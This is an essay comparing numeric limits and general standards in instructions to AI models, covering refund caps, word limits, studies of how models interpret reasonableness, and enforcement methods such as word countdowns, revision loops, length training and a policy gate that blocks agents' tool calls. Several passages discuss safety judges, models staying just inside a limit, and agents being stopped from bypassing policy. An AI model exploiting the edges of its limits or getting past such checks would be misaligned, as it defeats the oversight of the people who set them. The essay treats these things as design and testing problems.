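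When a limit is precise, people also know how far they can go. Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, notes that a person with bad motives can stay just inside a rule and exploit whatever it misses. A standard is harder to exploit because nobody knows exactly where it ends, though that uncertainty may also discourage harmless conduct. A model can end up at the limit without bad motives, as the trading model did when it bought up to its 15% ceiling.

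### The best case for each

A numeric limit is easy to predict and check. A shop owner who writes "up to $200" knows before the assistant goes live the most it may pay on a claim, and can check every payment with a short program. Two customers with the same claim get the same treatment. A customer with a long and moving story might persuade a model that $230 is reasonable, but can't argue that it is less than $200. The number also keeps the decision with the owner, who may know things the model doesn't, such as how much fraud the shop can absorb.

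Despite these advantages, a numeric limit also restricts some cases it doesn't need to, though the harm can be small. Under the instruction "Refund up to $200 without approval," the model passes a request to refund a $205 lamp to a person, so the limit only determines who decides. Length limits rarely work this way, because there is usually no one to approve a longer answer.

The argument for a standard is that the model applies it with the question in front of it, whereas the writer chose the number before seeing any of the cases. If the model can recognise that an answer needs a warning, a limit that leaves no room for the warning wastes that ability. A clerk who sees a rule misfire may also tell the manager, but a model can give the same truncated answer to thousands of people, and all of those answers will pass a word-count check.

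Much of the disagreement comes from differences between applications. A number is safer when its wording rarely conflicts with its purpose, or when the model's judgement is poor or easy to manipulate. A standard is safer when such conflicts are common or serious and the model handles them well. The choice also depends on whether the writer can review the model's judgements, because a writer who can't won't find out if they are bad.

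### What changes when a model applies the norm

Nay (2023) argues in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* that AI reverses the usual trade-off, in which a standard is easy to set but hard to apply. Instilling a standard through training takes a lot of resources, but the model can then easily apply it to situations that nobody listed in advance.

Nay illustrates the argument with an imaginary AI investment adviser. When its client tells it to maximise her expected wealth at retirement, it takes enormous risks. When its designers change the goal to maximising the chance of a comfortable minimum, it builds up wealth that she can't turn into cash. Each correction fixes the last failure but leaves room for another. Nay proposes adding an instruction to serve as a fiduciary, meaning someone with a legal duty to act in another person's interest. Courts have judged many alleged fiduciaries, so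 a model can learn what the word requires from the courts' opinions.

Nay tested models on questions built from court opinions. OpenAI's newest model at the time answered 78% correctly, its predecessor 73%, and a model from 2020 only 27%, which was worse than guessing. These models are now very old, and recognising a breach of duty in a court opinion is easier than acting well for a client when nobody has described the problem.

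Because the developer has already trained the model, "be brief" and "at most 100 words" are both easy to write in a prompt, though finding the right number still takes testing. How hard the number is to apply depends on its unit. A model can easily compare $230 with $200, but it has trouble tracking 100 words as it writes. A word limit can therefore be harder to apply than a standard of brevity, which is the opposite of what Kaplow expects for rules such as speed limits.

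Kaplow's point about frequency doesn't settle the choice either. A system prompt may govern millions of conversations, but that favours a rule only if the cases are alike. Most refund requests at one shop are similar, while the questions people ask a general assistant have little in common.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes how judges make a general standard more precise by applying it to varied cases, with each decision guiding and constraining the next. A model usually has no access to its decisions in other conversations, so "a reasonable refund" stays just as vague however many requests it handles. A prompt writer can supply precedents by including a few decided cases, such as "We refunded $240 when a lamp arrived broken and refused $90 when the customer had simply changed their mind."

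Changing models affects a general standard more than a number. Two versions of a model may interpret "be brief" differently, so the length of the responses can change even when the prompt doesn't. A limit of 100 words still means the same thing, even if the new model follows it less closely.

Rules need interpretation as well. Nay cites an experiment in which 52 programmers separately wrote code to enforce the same speed limits. When the experimenters ran the programs on the same driving data, the number and type of tickets varied considerably. Someone has to decide whether one mile per hour over the limit counts and whether ten minutes of speeding is one offence or several. A word limit raises similar questions, such as how to count hyphenated words, whether headings count and which text the limit covers, and it is less precise than it appears until its writer answers them.

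### How developers instruct their models

The two largest developers combine rules with judgement in their statements of how their models should behave. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules. It acknowledges that rules are more predictable and transparent, make violations easier to spot and are harder to manipulate. It wants firm rules mainly where errors would be severe or a model's judgement may not be robust enough.

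Anthropic is also cautious about narrow rules because a model trained to follow one even when it helps nobody may learn a broader lesson. Its constitution gives the example of a model trained to always recommend professional help when emotional topics come up. Such a model might come to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. This concern doesn't apply directly to a number in a prompt, because a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters.

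OpenAI's *Model Spec* asks models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its literal wording, and to give answers that are thorough but efficient and within any length limits. A model that did this would normally keep to a 100-word cap, but it would do better if it also knew the reason for the cap. If the instruction is "at most 100 words, because the panel cuts off the rest," the model knows that a longer answer will fail. It could make a rare exception if the reason were instead that readers are busy.

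Both documents describe what the companies want, so neither is evidence of what their models do. Advice on writing prompts is closer to practice. Anthropic's 2025 *Effective context engineering for AI agents* warns that some developers fill a prompt with brittle instructions for every situation, while others go to the opposite extreme and give guidance too vague for the model to follow.

#### Anthropic's rule for code comments

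By July 2026, Anthropic had moved further towards relying on judgement, at least for its newest models. The old system prompt for Claude Code told the model to write no comments (notes in code for human readers) by default and set a limit for any it did write: "Never write multi-paragraph docstrings or multi-line comment blocks — one short line max." (A docstring is a comment that documents a function or other unit of code.) The new prompt tells the model to write code that reads like the code around it and to "match its comment density, naming, and idiom".

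The old limit didn't suit every request, because some users wanted more documentation and some complicated code needed a longer explanation. It also conflicted with other instructions. A single request could include both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but the conflict took extra reasoning to resolve. Anthropic had accepted these drawbacks because older models would often have written incorrect comments without the limit. It dropped the limit when it judged that newer models could choose how much to comment without it.

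This is a clear account of an over-inclusive rule, but it is weak evidence that the standard works better. Anthropic reports no measurable loss on its coding evaluations, but that result covers all its cuts to the prompt, not just this line. Coding evaluations also typically run the finished program, and comments don't affect how it runs.

The replacement, "match the surrounding code", is also an unusually precise standard, because the model can inspect that code and a reviewer can make the same comparison afterwards. "Write a sensible number of comments" would have left the model to decide what is sensible. The instruction gives less guidance in a new project, where there is no code to match, and it will lead the model to copy bad habits in a project that has them. Writers of other prompts can use the same method, for example by asking for replies about as long as three sample replies.

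### GPT-5 and the federal judges

Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* compares how GPT-5 and 61 US federal judges decide a case under a rule and under a standard. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes the case, in which someone accepts a ride from a friend and is hurt in a traffic accident. The experiment also varied how sympathetic the parties were and where the accident happened. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges reportedly did so 52% of the time.

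The legal question was which state's law should govern the claim. Some US states follow a rule that applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Others use a standard and ask which state has the most significant relationship to the case. The judges followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With only 61 judges split between the two versions, the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference.

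GPT-5 made no errors, so its score can't show whether rules or standards are easier for it to apply. The result does weaken the worry that a model will apply any standard erratically. But this standard led to an answer that Posner and Saran could mark as correct, while "be brief" has no single correct response. The rule also wasn't numeric, so GPT-5 didn't have to count anything. The experiment therefore bears only indirectly on the choice between "at most 100 words" and "be brief".

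The writer of a norm also doesn't always want a perfect score. In an earlier study, *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 federal judges had also decided. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions. As Norton (2025), a US bankruptcy judge, points out, Posner and Saran regard the judges' willingness to depart from a rule as a strength, because following it can produce a bad outcome. They also note that GPT-4o decided much as law students did, and take this as a sign that it was a worse judge than the professionals.

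Whether such departures are good depends on what the limit is for. A shop owner doesn't want an assistant to waive the $200 limit for sympathetic customers, but might be glad if it broke a 100-word cap to warn someone that two cleaning products are dangerous together.

### What models consider reasonable

If an instruction gives a general standard instead of a number, the model may still supply a number. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people about 25 quantities that the law might judge by reasonableness. About half of the people gave the reasonable amount, and the rest gave the ideal amount. Each model answered every question 20 times.

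The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the human ones, but some typical values were far apart.

| Reasonable amount | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
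| Ban on working for a competitor after leaving a job | 6 months | 12 months |

The models also tended to agree with one another more than people did. When Patel and colleagues asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home, nearly all the models' answers were 24 hours. At least half of their answers about the price of a demonstration permit were exactly $50, while people's answers typically differed from their median by $75. Patel and colleagues conclude that models sometimes treat a standard like a rule. However, the models disagreed far more than people did about how long the government may detain an immigrant.

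The conclusion is limited because Patel and colleagues told the models to give a number without any reasoning, and the questions described no circumstances. A model that always answers 24 hours to such a question might still accept one hour's notice when a pipe has burst. California law presumes that 24 hours is reasonable notice, so some of the agreement may reflect legal knowledge. All the models also date from 2024 or 2025.

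Even so, the finding matters to anyone who writes "refund a reasonable amount", because the model may default to a figure that the shop's owner has never seen. The owner can test for this before launch by describing ten typical complaints and asking the model several times for a reasonable refund for each. If the answers cluster at $50 whatever the complaint, the standard is working as a hidden cap, but if they vary with the severity of the damage, the model is using judgement as intended.

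### Stricter and looser policies

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) measures how much a model's decisions change when a verbal threshold is reworded. The models read a written safety policy and a record of another AI agent's actions, then labelled the actions safe or unsafe. The strict and lenient policies covered the same risks but set different thresholds, such as "any violation" in a strict policy and "clear and significant violations" in a lenient one.

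Models evidently respond in the right direction to the strength of a standard. Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one on the same 200 records changed 32% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts, 59% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 70.5% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Across all five models, 515 of the 516 changes went from unsafe to safe.

The size of the effect is harder to predict. A writer who replaces "any violation" with "clear and significant violations" can't tell from the words whether a third or two-thirds of the verdicts will change. Raising a refund limit from $200 to $250 has a more predictable effect, since it should only change decisions on refunds between those amounts. The share of verdicts that change would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because Weng and colleagues deliberately included many ambiguous records.

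Weng and colleagues also rewrote the policy without changing its meaning, and three annotators confirmed that each rewrite was equivalent. Moving the exceptions to a separate section at the start changed DeepSeek's verdicts 9.1 percentage points more often than running the same prompt again. Changes to the policy's meaning had several times the effect of cosmetic ones, so the figures don't support the paper's claim that models react to both with comparable strength. GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts changed no more often under the equivalent rewrites than when the same prompt was rerun. For several smaller models, though, how they apply a standard does depend partly on how the text is arranged.

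None of these policies contained a numeric threshold, so the study can't show whether a number would have been more stable. The WISE tests showed that exact word counts are also sensitive to wording.

### "Brief" or a number

*Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* comes closer to a direct comparison. A program made small edits to how-to questions, such as "How to cook an omelette?", to make the model keep to a word limit. An edit succeeded if the answer had fewer than 50 words, but the program that proposed the edits didn't have that number. Gemini 2.5 Flash then used thousands of results to write a list of good and bad strategies for each model.

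Low, explicit word counts were among the good strategies for limiting length. Words such as "brief" or "concise" were listed as unreliable on their own for GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and both Gemini 2.5 models. Adding a structure helped, and "a short paragraph" was a good strategy for GPT-5. So was asking for a single paragraph, which limits length with an easily tracked number.

The lists contain real information about the models. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* reports that when the program used them to edit new questions, its success rate rose from about 33% to 86% with GPT-5 and from 30% to 49% with GPT-4o.

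But the test favours numeric limits, because an answer passes only if it has fewer than 50 words. A prompt that asks for 40 words therefore has an advantage over one that asks for a brief answer. If someone asks for a brief explanation of how to cook an omelette and gets 60 clear words, most people would call the answer brief, yet the checker marks it as a failure. The study shows that "brief" is a poor way to get fewer than 50 words, but not that it is a poor way to get a suitably short answer, because nobody checked whether the 40-word answers left out a step.

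### A matched test

Very little research compares a numeric limit with a general standard for the same requirement. Lee and colleagues' mathematics tests and the study of image descriptions come close, but neither includes cases where following the number conflicts with its purpose, which is where the choice matters most.

A writer can compare a number with a general standard on a small scale by testing two prompts that are identical except for one instruction. One prompt contains "Answer in at most 100 words" and the other contains "Make the answer as short as the question allows". The test questions have to include some where the two instructions agree and some where they don't.

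| Question | Shortest complete answer | What the 100-word cap does |
|---|---|---|
| When does the shop close on Sunday? | 10 words | permits 90 words of padding |
| Why do leaves change colour in autumn? | 85 words | fits the purpose |
| Can I use bleach on tiles that I have just treated with an acid limescale remover? | 130 words, all needed for the warning | forbids the complete answer |

Each question needs a list of required facts. Before the test, someone who knows the subject should also write the shortest answer that includes them all. For the bleach question, the answer might need to say that the mixture releases chlorine gas, how to rinse the tiles first, what to do if the person has already mixed the two, and when to call for medical help. A second person should then try to cut the answer to under 100 words without losing any of this. If they succeed, the case doesn't test a conflict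 between the word limit and the required facts, and the writer needs a harder one.

The shortest complete answer also makes the standard easier to score. Each answer's score is its length divided by the length of the shortest complete one. A complete 150-word answer to the bleach question scores about 1.15, close to the ideal of 1. A 95-word answer about Sunday closing scores 9.5, although it is within the word cap. An answer that leaves out a required fact fails regardless of its score.

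The writer should also decide in advance how the model should answer the bleach question under the cap. It might give the full 130 words, include most of the warning and drop the medical advice, or state the main danger in 40 words and point to a page with the rest. If the display cuts off everything after 100 words, the full answer could lose its most important sentence, so the short version with a pointer is best. If the cap is only meant to save readers' time, the full answer is better.

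A third prompt can test whether a more detailed rule works as well as the standard: "Answer in at most 100 words, unless a safety warning needs more." This should fix the bleach answer, but the writer had already anticipated the need for safety warnings. A fairer test adds a question that needs a longer answer for a different reason, such as a tax question where leaving out a deadline would cost the reader money. If the model omits the deadline to stay within 100 words, the exception works only for the case the writer anticipated. If the model answers both questions well under the standard, the test has shown the advantage that the standard's supporters claim.

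The writer should run each question several times, because the two prompts may produce answers that differ in consistency as well as in average length. The writer should also try a second wording of the standard, such as "Don't use more words than the reader needs", to see how heavily the length of the answers depends on the phrasing.

Random samples of real questions are a poor source of conflict cases. If one question in 200 needs more than 100 words, a sample of 100 has about a 61% chance of containing none. The writer has to create these cases and then allow for their rarity when weighing the results.

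Suppose the cap makes the model drop part of the warning in four out of five such cases, while the standard keeps every warning complete but lets 30% of ordinary answers run past 100 words. Over 1,000 questions, the cap would leave four warnings incomplete and the standard would produce about 300 overlong answers, or roughly 75 for every warning saved. That is a good trade-off for a service that gives advice on cleaning products. If a service only answers questions about opening hours and delivery dates, the dangerous case may never come up, and the number is the simpler choice.

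## Enforcing a limit that the model does not keep

A model can break even a well-chosen, clearly worded limit in one answer out of five. The remaining remedies differ in how much they leave to the model. A prompt can tell the model to write out its count as it goes, while code in a payment system can refuse a $230 refund that exceeds the limit, whatever the model decides. Stricter remedies are more reliable, but they take less account of context. For example, code that cuts an answer off after 100 words will remove a safety warning that starts at word 101.

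### Counting aloud

A model keeps only a rough internal count as it writes, but it can read any number it has already written. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* presents a prompt called CAPEL that uses this ability by making the model number every word. If the user wants a six-word sentence about autumn, for example, the model numbers each of the six words as it writes.

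1. The model writes the marker `<6>` and then one word.
2. It writes `<5>` and the next word, and goes on lowering the marker by one.
3. After the word that follows `<1>`, it writes `<0>` and stops.
4. Software removes the markers before the user sees the text.

```
<6>Leaves <5>turn <4>yellow <3>as <2>days <1>shorten. <0>
```

The model only has to subtract one from the last marker, not track how many words it has written. A marker every five words would use fewer tokens, but the model would then have to count the words in between. The eleven models in the study counted the words in one- or two-word sentences correctly at least 95% of the time, but in ten-word sentences less than 20% of the time on average.

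The table shows how often six of the models hit the exact length when asked for passages of 1 to 1,000 words on any topic.

| Model | Plain request | CAPEL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.9% | 94.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.3% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% | 72.1% |
| o4-mini | 41.6% | 51.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.6% | 38.9% |

A passage on any topic is an easy case, because the model can use whatever words fit. On 175 real questions and tasks with set lengths, the countdown raised the share of GPT-4.1's answers that hit the length from 9.7% to 74.9%. (The paper's abstract puts this figure above 95%, but its table of results doesn't.) A judge model's quality score for the answers fell from 4.84 to 4.06, perhaps because a word-by-word countdown leaves little room to plan. When GPT-4.1 drafted freely and then rewrote the draft with the countdown in the same response, it hit the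 length 66.9% of the time and scored 5.33. GPT-4o lost almost no quality even without a draft.

The countdown makes misses rarer, but it can also make them much larger. With a plain request for a 50-word summary, Qwen3-8B hit the length 5% of the time and was off by about 7 words on average. With CAPEL it hit the length 91% of the time, but the average error rose to 111 words, so the 9% that missed must have been off by about 1,200 words on average. A countdown therefore also needs a maximum length enforced by software. o4-mini sometimes refused to continue or stopped after a few markers, and the researchers suspect that it treated the countdown as a request to reveal its reasoning.

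The paper doesn't measure how many extra tokens CAPEL uses, but we can estimate it. A 100-word answer takes about 133 tokens, and CAPEL adds 101 markers. If each marker takes two or three tokens, the model writes 335 to 436 tokens, or about 2.5 to 3.3 times as many as without them. That may be acceptable for a headline that must have exactly eight words, but it's hard to justify for a cap, which the model can meet by finishing early.

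### Drafting, counting and revising

A program can count the words and leave the model to decide what to cut. The model writes a draft, and the program counts the words and, if there are too many, sends back a message such as "This draft has 118 words. Cut it to at most 100." This repeats until a draft passes or the attempts run out.

In *Length Value Model*, Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of using extra attempts. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the exact targets from their token version of *LIFEBench*.

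| Method | Model calls | Average deviation | Length score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1 | 71% | 30.9 |
| CAPEL | 1 | 141% | 28.8 |
| Eight answers, keeping the closest | 8 | 29% | 58.1 |
| Writing in segments, with the count fed back after each | 8 | 16% | 66.6 |
| Repeated revision | 8 | 14% | 71.3 |

With the same number of calls, feedback and revision did clearly better than writing eight separate answers and keeping the one closest to the target. CAPEL did slightly worse than the plain request. The most likely reason is that it counts words while these targets were in tokens, since even smaller models had benefited from it when the target was in words.

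On the 175 questions from the CAPEL study, GPT-4.1 hit the exact length 67.4% of the time when it revised its answers and could see all its earlier drafts, and its quality score rose to 5.78. Revision was a little less exact than the countdown but produced much better answers. It took 8.2 revisions on average, and the user has to wait for all of them. o4-mini hit the exact length 87.4% of the time with about two revisions. A cap should take fewer rounds than an exact target because any draft below the number passes.

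### Training a model to keep to a length

A developer who controls the model's parameters can train it to follow length limits. For example, Zhang and colleagues built LARFT to close the gap between recognizing a length and acting on it.

Researchers trained models only to count the words in finished texts, which hardly changed how well the models followed length instructions. Qwen2.5-3B's *LIFEBench* score went from 46.0 to 46.8, and Llama-3.2-3B's from 40.9 to 40.7. But when the researchers then rewarded models for writing the right length, those with counting practice scored 3.9 points higher on average than those without. Knowing how to count evidently helps a model only once it also practises writing to a set length.

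LARFT trains both skills together, using 8,732 instructions in English and Chinese that ask for 10 to 4,000 words.

1. The model writes four answers to an instruction, and a program counts the words in each.
2. Each answer earns a reward of max(0, 1 − |length − target| / target).
3. GRPO, the algorithm from the IFBench training experiments, makes the better answers more likely.
4. The software shows the model its own answers again, asks how many words each contains, and trains it on the true number.
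5. The counting exercises have the most weight at the start of training and fade out by the end.

If the target is 100 words, answers of 80, 95, 110 and 150 words score 0.80, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50. The 150-word answer follows the instruction poorly, but the model can still learn from it in step 4 because it is a good example of a 150-word text.

The table gives length scores on *LIFEBench* for targets below 4,000 words.

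| Model | Before training | Length reward only | LARFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.0 | 54.1 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 70.9 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.9 | 64.0 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9 | 67.4 | 77.5 |

Qwen2.5-7B's average deviation fell from 31% to 11%. Training it to imitate sample answers of the right length made it worse, lowering its score to 30.1. The researchers suggest that this is because the samples include only successes, which don't show where the boundary lies.

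LARFT's effect on other skills varied. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 82.5% to 74.5%, while Qwen2.5-7B's rose slightly. The text of the paper, however, gives 2 points as the largest drop in general ability. A developer who trains for length should therefore retest unrelated skills afterwards.

The reward also treats every number as an exact target, which may teach a model to pad its answers towards a cap. Giving full reward to any complete answer below the cap would avoid this.

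### Steering each token

The Length Value Model leaves the writing model unchanged and adds a second model that estimates, after every token, how much text remains. Software then uses the estimate to influence which token comes next.

The training data need no human labels. The researchers collected answers to prompts from three datasets, with about 1.42 million coding examples, 529,000 from ordinary chats and 103,000 from mathematics. Once an answer is complete, the software can label every position in it, since 60 tokens remain at token 40 of a 100-token answer. Answers range from a few tokens to more than 32,000, so the second model learns a compressed value *V* instead of the raw number of remaining tokens *r*:

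V = −(1 − γ^*r*)

Here γ is a constant slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, *V* is about −0.10 when 10 tokens remain, −0.63 when 100 remain and −0.99 when 500 remain. A value close to 0 means the answer is about to end.

At each step, the writing model generates its most likely next tokens, and the second model estimates how much text would follow each one. For an exact target, the software picks the token whose estimate best matches the number of tokens still needed. In math answers, words such as "wait" and "try" tended to go with a longer remaining text and "therefore" with a shorter one.

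This raised Qwen2.5-7B's exact score from 30.9 to 64.8 in a single pass. Adding repeated revision brought the score to 83.6 with an average deviation of 6%, the best result in the comparison. The floor score rose from 89.1 to 99.5, but the cap score fell from 98.5 to 96.1.

To enforce a cap, the software picks the token that leads to the earliest ending. This rule doesn't use the cap's number, so it favors a short answer as strongly under a cap of 1,000 tokens as under one of 50. A writer who wants a full answer within a generous cap would do better without this rule.

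Writing took 4.55 times as long when the second model checked every token, and 1.9 times as long when it skipped steps where the writing model was already fairly sure of the next token. The method works only where the developer can intervene in the choice of tokens, which usually means running the model on their own servers. The second model learns from one model's answers, and the researchers haven't established how accurate its estimates are for an unrelated model.

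Software can also use the estimates to make tokens that lead to shorter answers somewhat more likely. Qwen2.5-3B answered about 63% of school mathematics problems correctly this way, with answers averaging roughly 200 tokens. Cutting answers off at a point that gave the same average length left only about 6% correct.

### Limits set outside the prompt

That 6% shows that a software maximum, though it always holds, can cut off the part that matters. The obvious remedy is to state a limit in the prompt as well.

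An experiment in *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) seems to compare the two approaches directly. It tested eight models on 11,465 questions under several conditions, two of which had a software cut-off at 20 tokens.

| | Shortened question | Shortened answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question | at most 15 tokens, only nouns and numbers | complete |
| Length request in the prompt | none | at most 15 tokens |
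| Software cut-off | 20 tokens | 20 tokens |
| Average output | 19.8 tokens | 9.9 tokens |
| Overruns reported | 99.0% above 15 tokens | 0% above 20 tokens |

The 99% overrun rate comes from models that were never asked to keep their answers to 15 tokens, so it doesn't show how often models ignore that request. Adeyemi and colleagues describe these models as "asked to compress to 15 tokens", but in that condition the limit applied to the question, and the prompt set no limit on the answer. The 0% rate with the cut-off was certain in advance, because the software stopped every output at 20 tokens. Adeyemi and colleagues don't report how many of the answers written under the 15-token request went over 15. Those answers averaged 9.9 tokens, which suggests that the request kept most of them below the cut-off, but the questions also differed, so the short answers can't be attributed to the request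 alone.

Such a short answer is more useful for some tasks than others. GPT-4o answered 90.8% of yes/no questions correctly with the 15-token request, compared with 87.6% when asked to reason in full sentences. On mathematics problems, the 15-token request lowered its accuracy from 91.5% to 57.5%.

For a cap of 100 words, a writer could state the cap in the prompt and set the cut-off at 200 tokens. The cut-off would stop an answer that is much too long without truncating one that is a few words over. Providers usually report whether an output reached the cut-off, so the application can discard a truncated answer instead of showing it.

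A model that reasons before answering needs a much higher cut-off. In the 20-token condition, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B used up its tokens on hidden reasoning and got almost every question wrong. Adeyemi and colleagues left Kimi-K2.6 out of their averages because, when asked for short answers, it returned no visible text for 99 to 100% of questions, even with a cut-off of 300 tokens.

#### Reasoning budgets

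Some services let a developer request a separate limit on reasoning tokens, but the limit may have no effect. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) examined whether longer reasoning reduces bias, using 12,350 calls to seven models through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many providers. The study also recorded the number of reasoning tokens per call. The table shows the averages for the four reasoning models.

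| Ceiling | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3, thinking version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

When the ceiling was 1,024 tokens, 79% of DeepSeek-R1's calls and 52% of Qwen3's exceeded it. Both models reasoned at length even when the ceiling was 0. Claude never exceeded its ceiling. GPT-5.1 used about the same number of tokens at all three positive ceilings, because OpenAI's reasoning models accept only an effort level and the gateway converts the ceiling into one.

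The ceiling was a setting in the request, not a sentence in the prompt, and nothing enforced it for DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3, so these overruns don't show that either model disobeyed an instruction. The same models might stay within a ceiling on a service that enforces one. A developer who depends on a reasoning budget should therefore log the reported reasoning tokens for each call, as Kraishan did.

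A limit on the visible answer doesn't control the cost of reasoning either. When GPT-5.4 answered yes/no questions without a length limit, about 56 tokens were visible, but about 198 were billed. Asking for terse answers shortened only the visible part, which saved little or nothing.

### Trimming and rejecting outputs

After the model writes a response, a program can measure its length exactly and then trim or reject it. Trimming guarantees that the response isn't too long, and it doesn't require another call to the model. Removing the sixth item from a list limited to five usually does little harm. Prose is harder to trim, and it's better to cut after the last complete sentence that fits than mid-sentence. The prompt should then ask for the most important point first, since the end may be cut.

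Not every limit needs to be enforced in code. In *Scriptorium*, Pirmoradi, Momeni and colleagues (2026) describe a library search system with seven AI agents, each with an output limit in its prompt. Five of them write text for people to read, and the developers rely on the model to keep those limits. The other two suggest search queries that the interface turns into clickable buttons. Malformed output would break the buttons, so code also limits each query to seven words, and limits one agent to five queries and the other to one.

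This is a sensible way to divide the work, although Pirmoradi and colleagues report no compliance rates for either group. Trimming makes the query fit the button but can change its meaning. If the code keeps the first seven words of "effects of sleep loss on memory in older adults", the query ends in "in" and no longer mentions older adults. Rejecting the query and asking for a shorter one would avoid that, but would require another call.

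### How much retries help

Suppose a model keeps a limit 80% of the time, and the application asks again whenever an output fails. If the attempts are independent, the chance that three in a row fail is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 0.8%. This costs little, because most requests need only one call. The average is 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 = 1.24 calls per request.

However, attempts at the same prompt are often not independent. The 80% is an average over easy and hard prompts, and a question that needs 130 words is just as hard to answer in 100 on the third try. Suppose the model complies 95% of the time on three-quarters of the prompts and 35% of the time on the rest. The average is 80%, but three attempts leave 6.9% of requests without a valid answer, nearly nine times as many as if the attempts were independent. A low temperature makes retries less useful because the attempts are more alike. With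 no randomness, the second and third attempts will usually repeat the first.

GPT-4.1 hit the exact length on 9.7% of the CAPEL questions with a plain request. At that rate, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 78% of the time. A method that made up to 15 revisions reached only 32.0% without keeping the earlier drafts in the conversation, and 67.4% when the model could see all its drafts. The comparison with independent attempts is loose, because the method revised a current draft each time.

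Each retry should therefore change something. The application can give the model the measured length, ask for 80 words when the limit is 100, or switch to another model. It also needs a fallback for when every attempt fails, such as trimming the text or passing the request to a person. To measure how much retries help, a developer can send 100 typical prompts three times each and count how many fail all three times. The checker should also test the content, or the loop may accept a short refusal.

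### Checks on actions

A program can trim a long answer before anyone sees it, but it may not be able to recover a $230 refund, so a limit on actions needs a check before the action takes place. For the $200 limit per customer, the payment tool can look up earlier refunds in the payment records, add the new amount and refuse any call that takes the total above $200. Even if the model misreads the limit or misses last week's refund, no customer is overpaid. The model can still offer money it can't send or refuse a refund it should have paid, so this check doesn't replace the tests of its decisions.

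Writing one such check is easy, but a long policy may need dozens. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a four-step system that compiles a written policy into checks on an agent's tool calls.

1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules, choosing conditions from a fixed list that people have prepared. It does this five times, and only rules that win a majority survive.
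3. A program looks for rules that can't work, then repairs or rejects them.
4. The remaining rules go into a gate that allows or blocks each tool call.

The gate relies only on tool results and the user's messages, so the agent can't get past it by claiming that a customer agreed to something. When the gate blocks a call, it returns an error that names the rule, and the agent can try another approach. Each decision takes microseconds and needs no language model. To enforce a refund limit this way, someone would have to make sure the list included a condition that adds up earlier refunds and compares the total with $200.

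In simulated customer-service tasks with a small open model, the gate reduced the share of data-changing calls that broke policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The 66.3% figure depends on a strict reading of when customers must confirm a change, and a more lenient reading gives 36.8%. The agent also made fewer data-changing calls for the airline, 116 instead of 353, but it became significantly more likely to complete the same airline task in each of two, three or four repeated trials.

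The compiled rules need checking too. In step 3, Yu and colleagues had to repair or reject 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% for the shop. One candidate required the agent to authenticate the customer before using any tool, including the authentication tools, so the agent could never have used any of them.

Other rules run without errors but do the wrong thing. In a test with a telephone company's policy, a clause required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The system turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. The researchers found the mistake by replaying old conversations through the gate. The rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in tasks that the agent had completed successfully.

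A hand-written refund check can fail in the same way. If the payment system works in cents and the code compares the amount with 200, it will block every refund above $2. Replaying a week of past refunds through the check would reveal this before any customer noticed.
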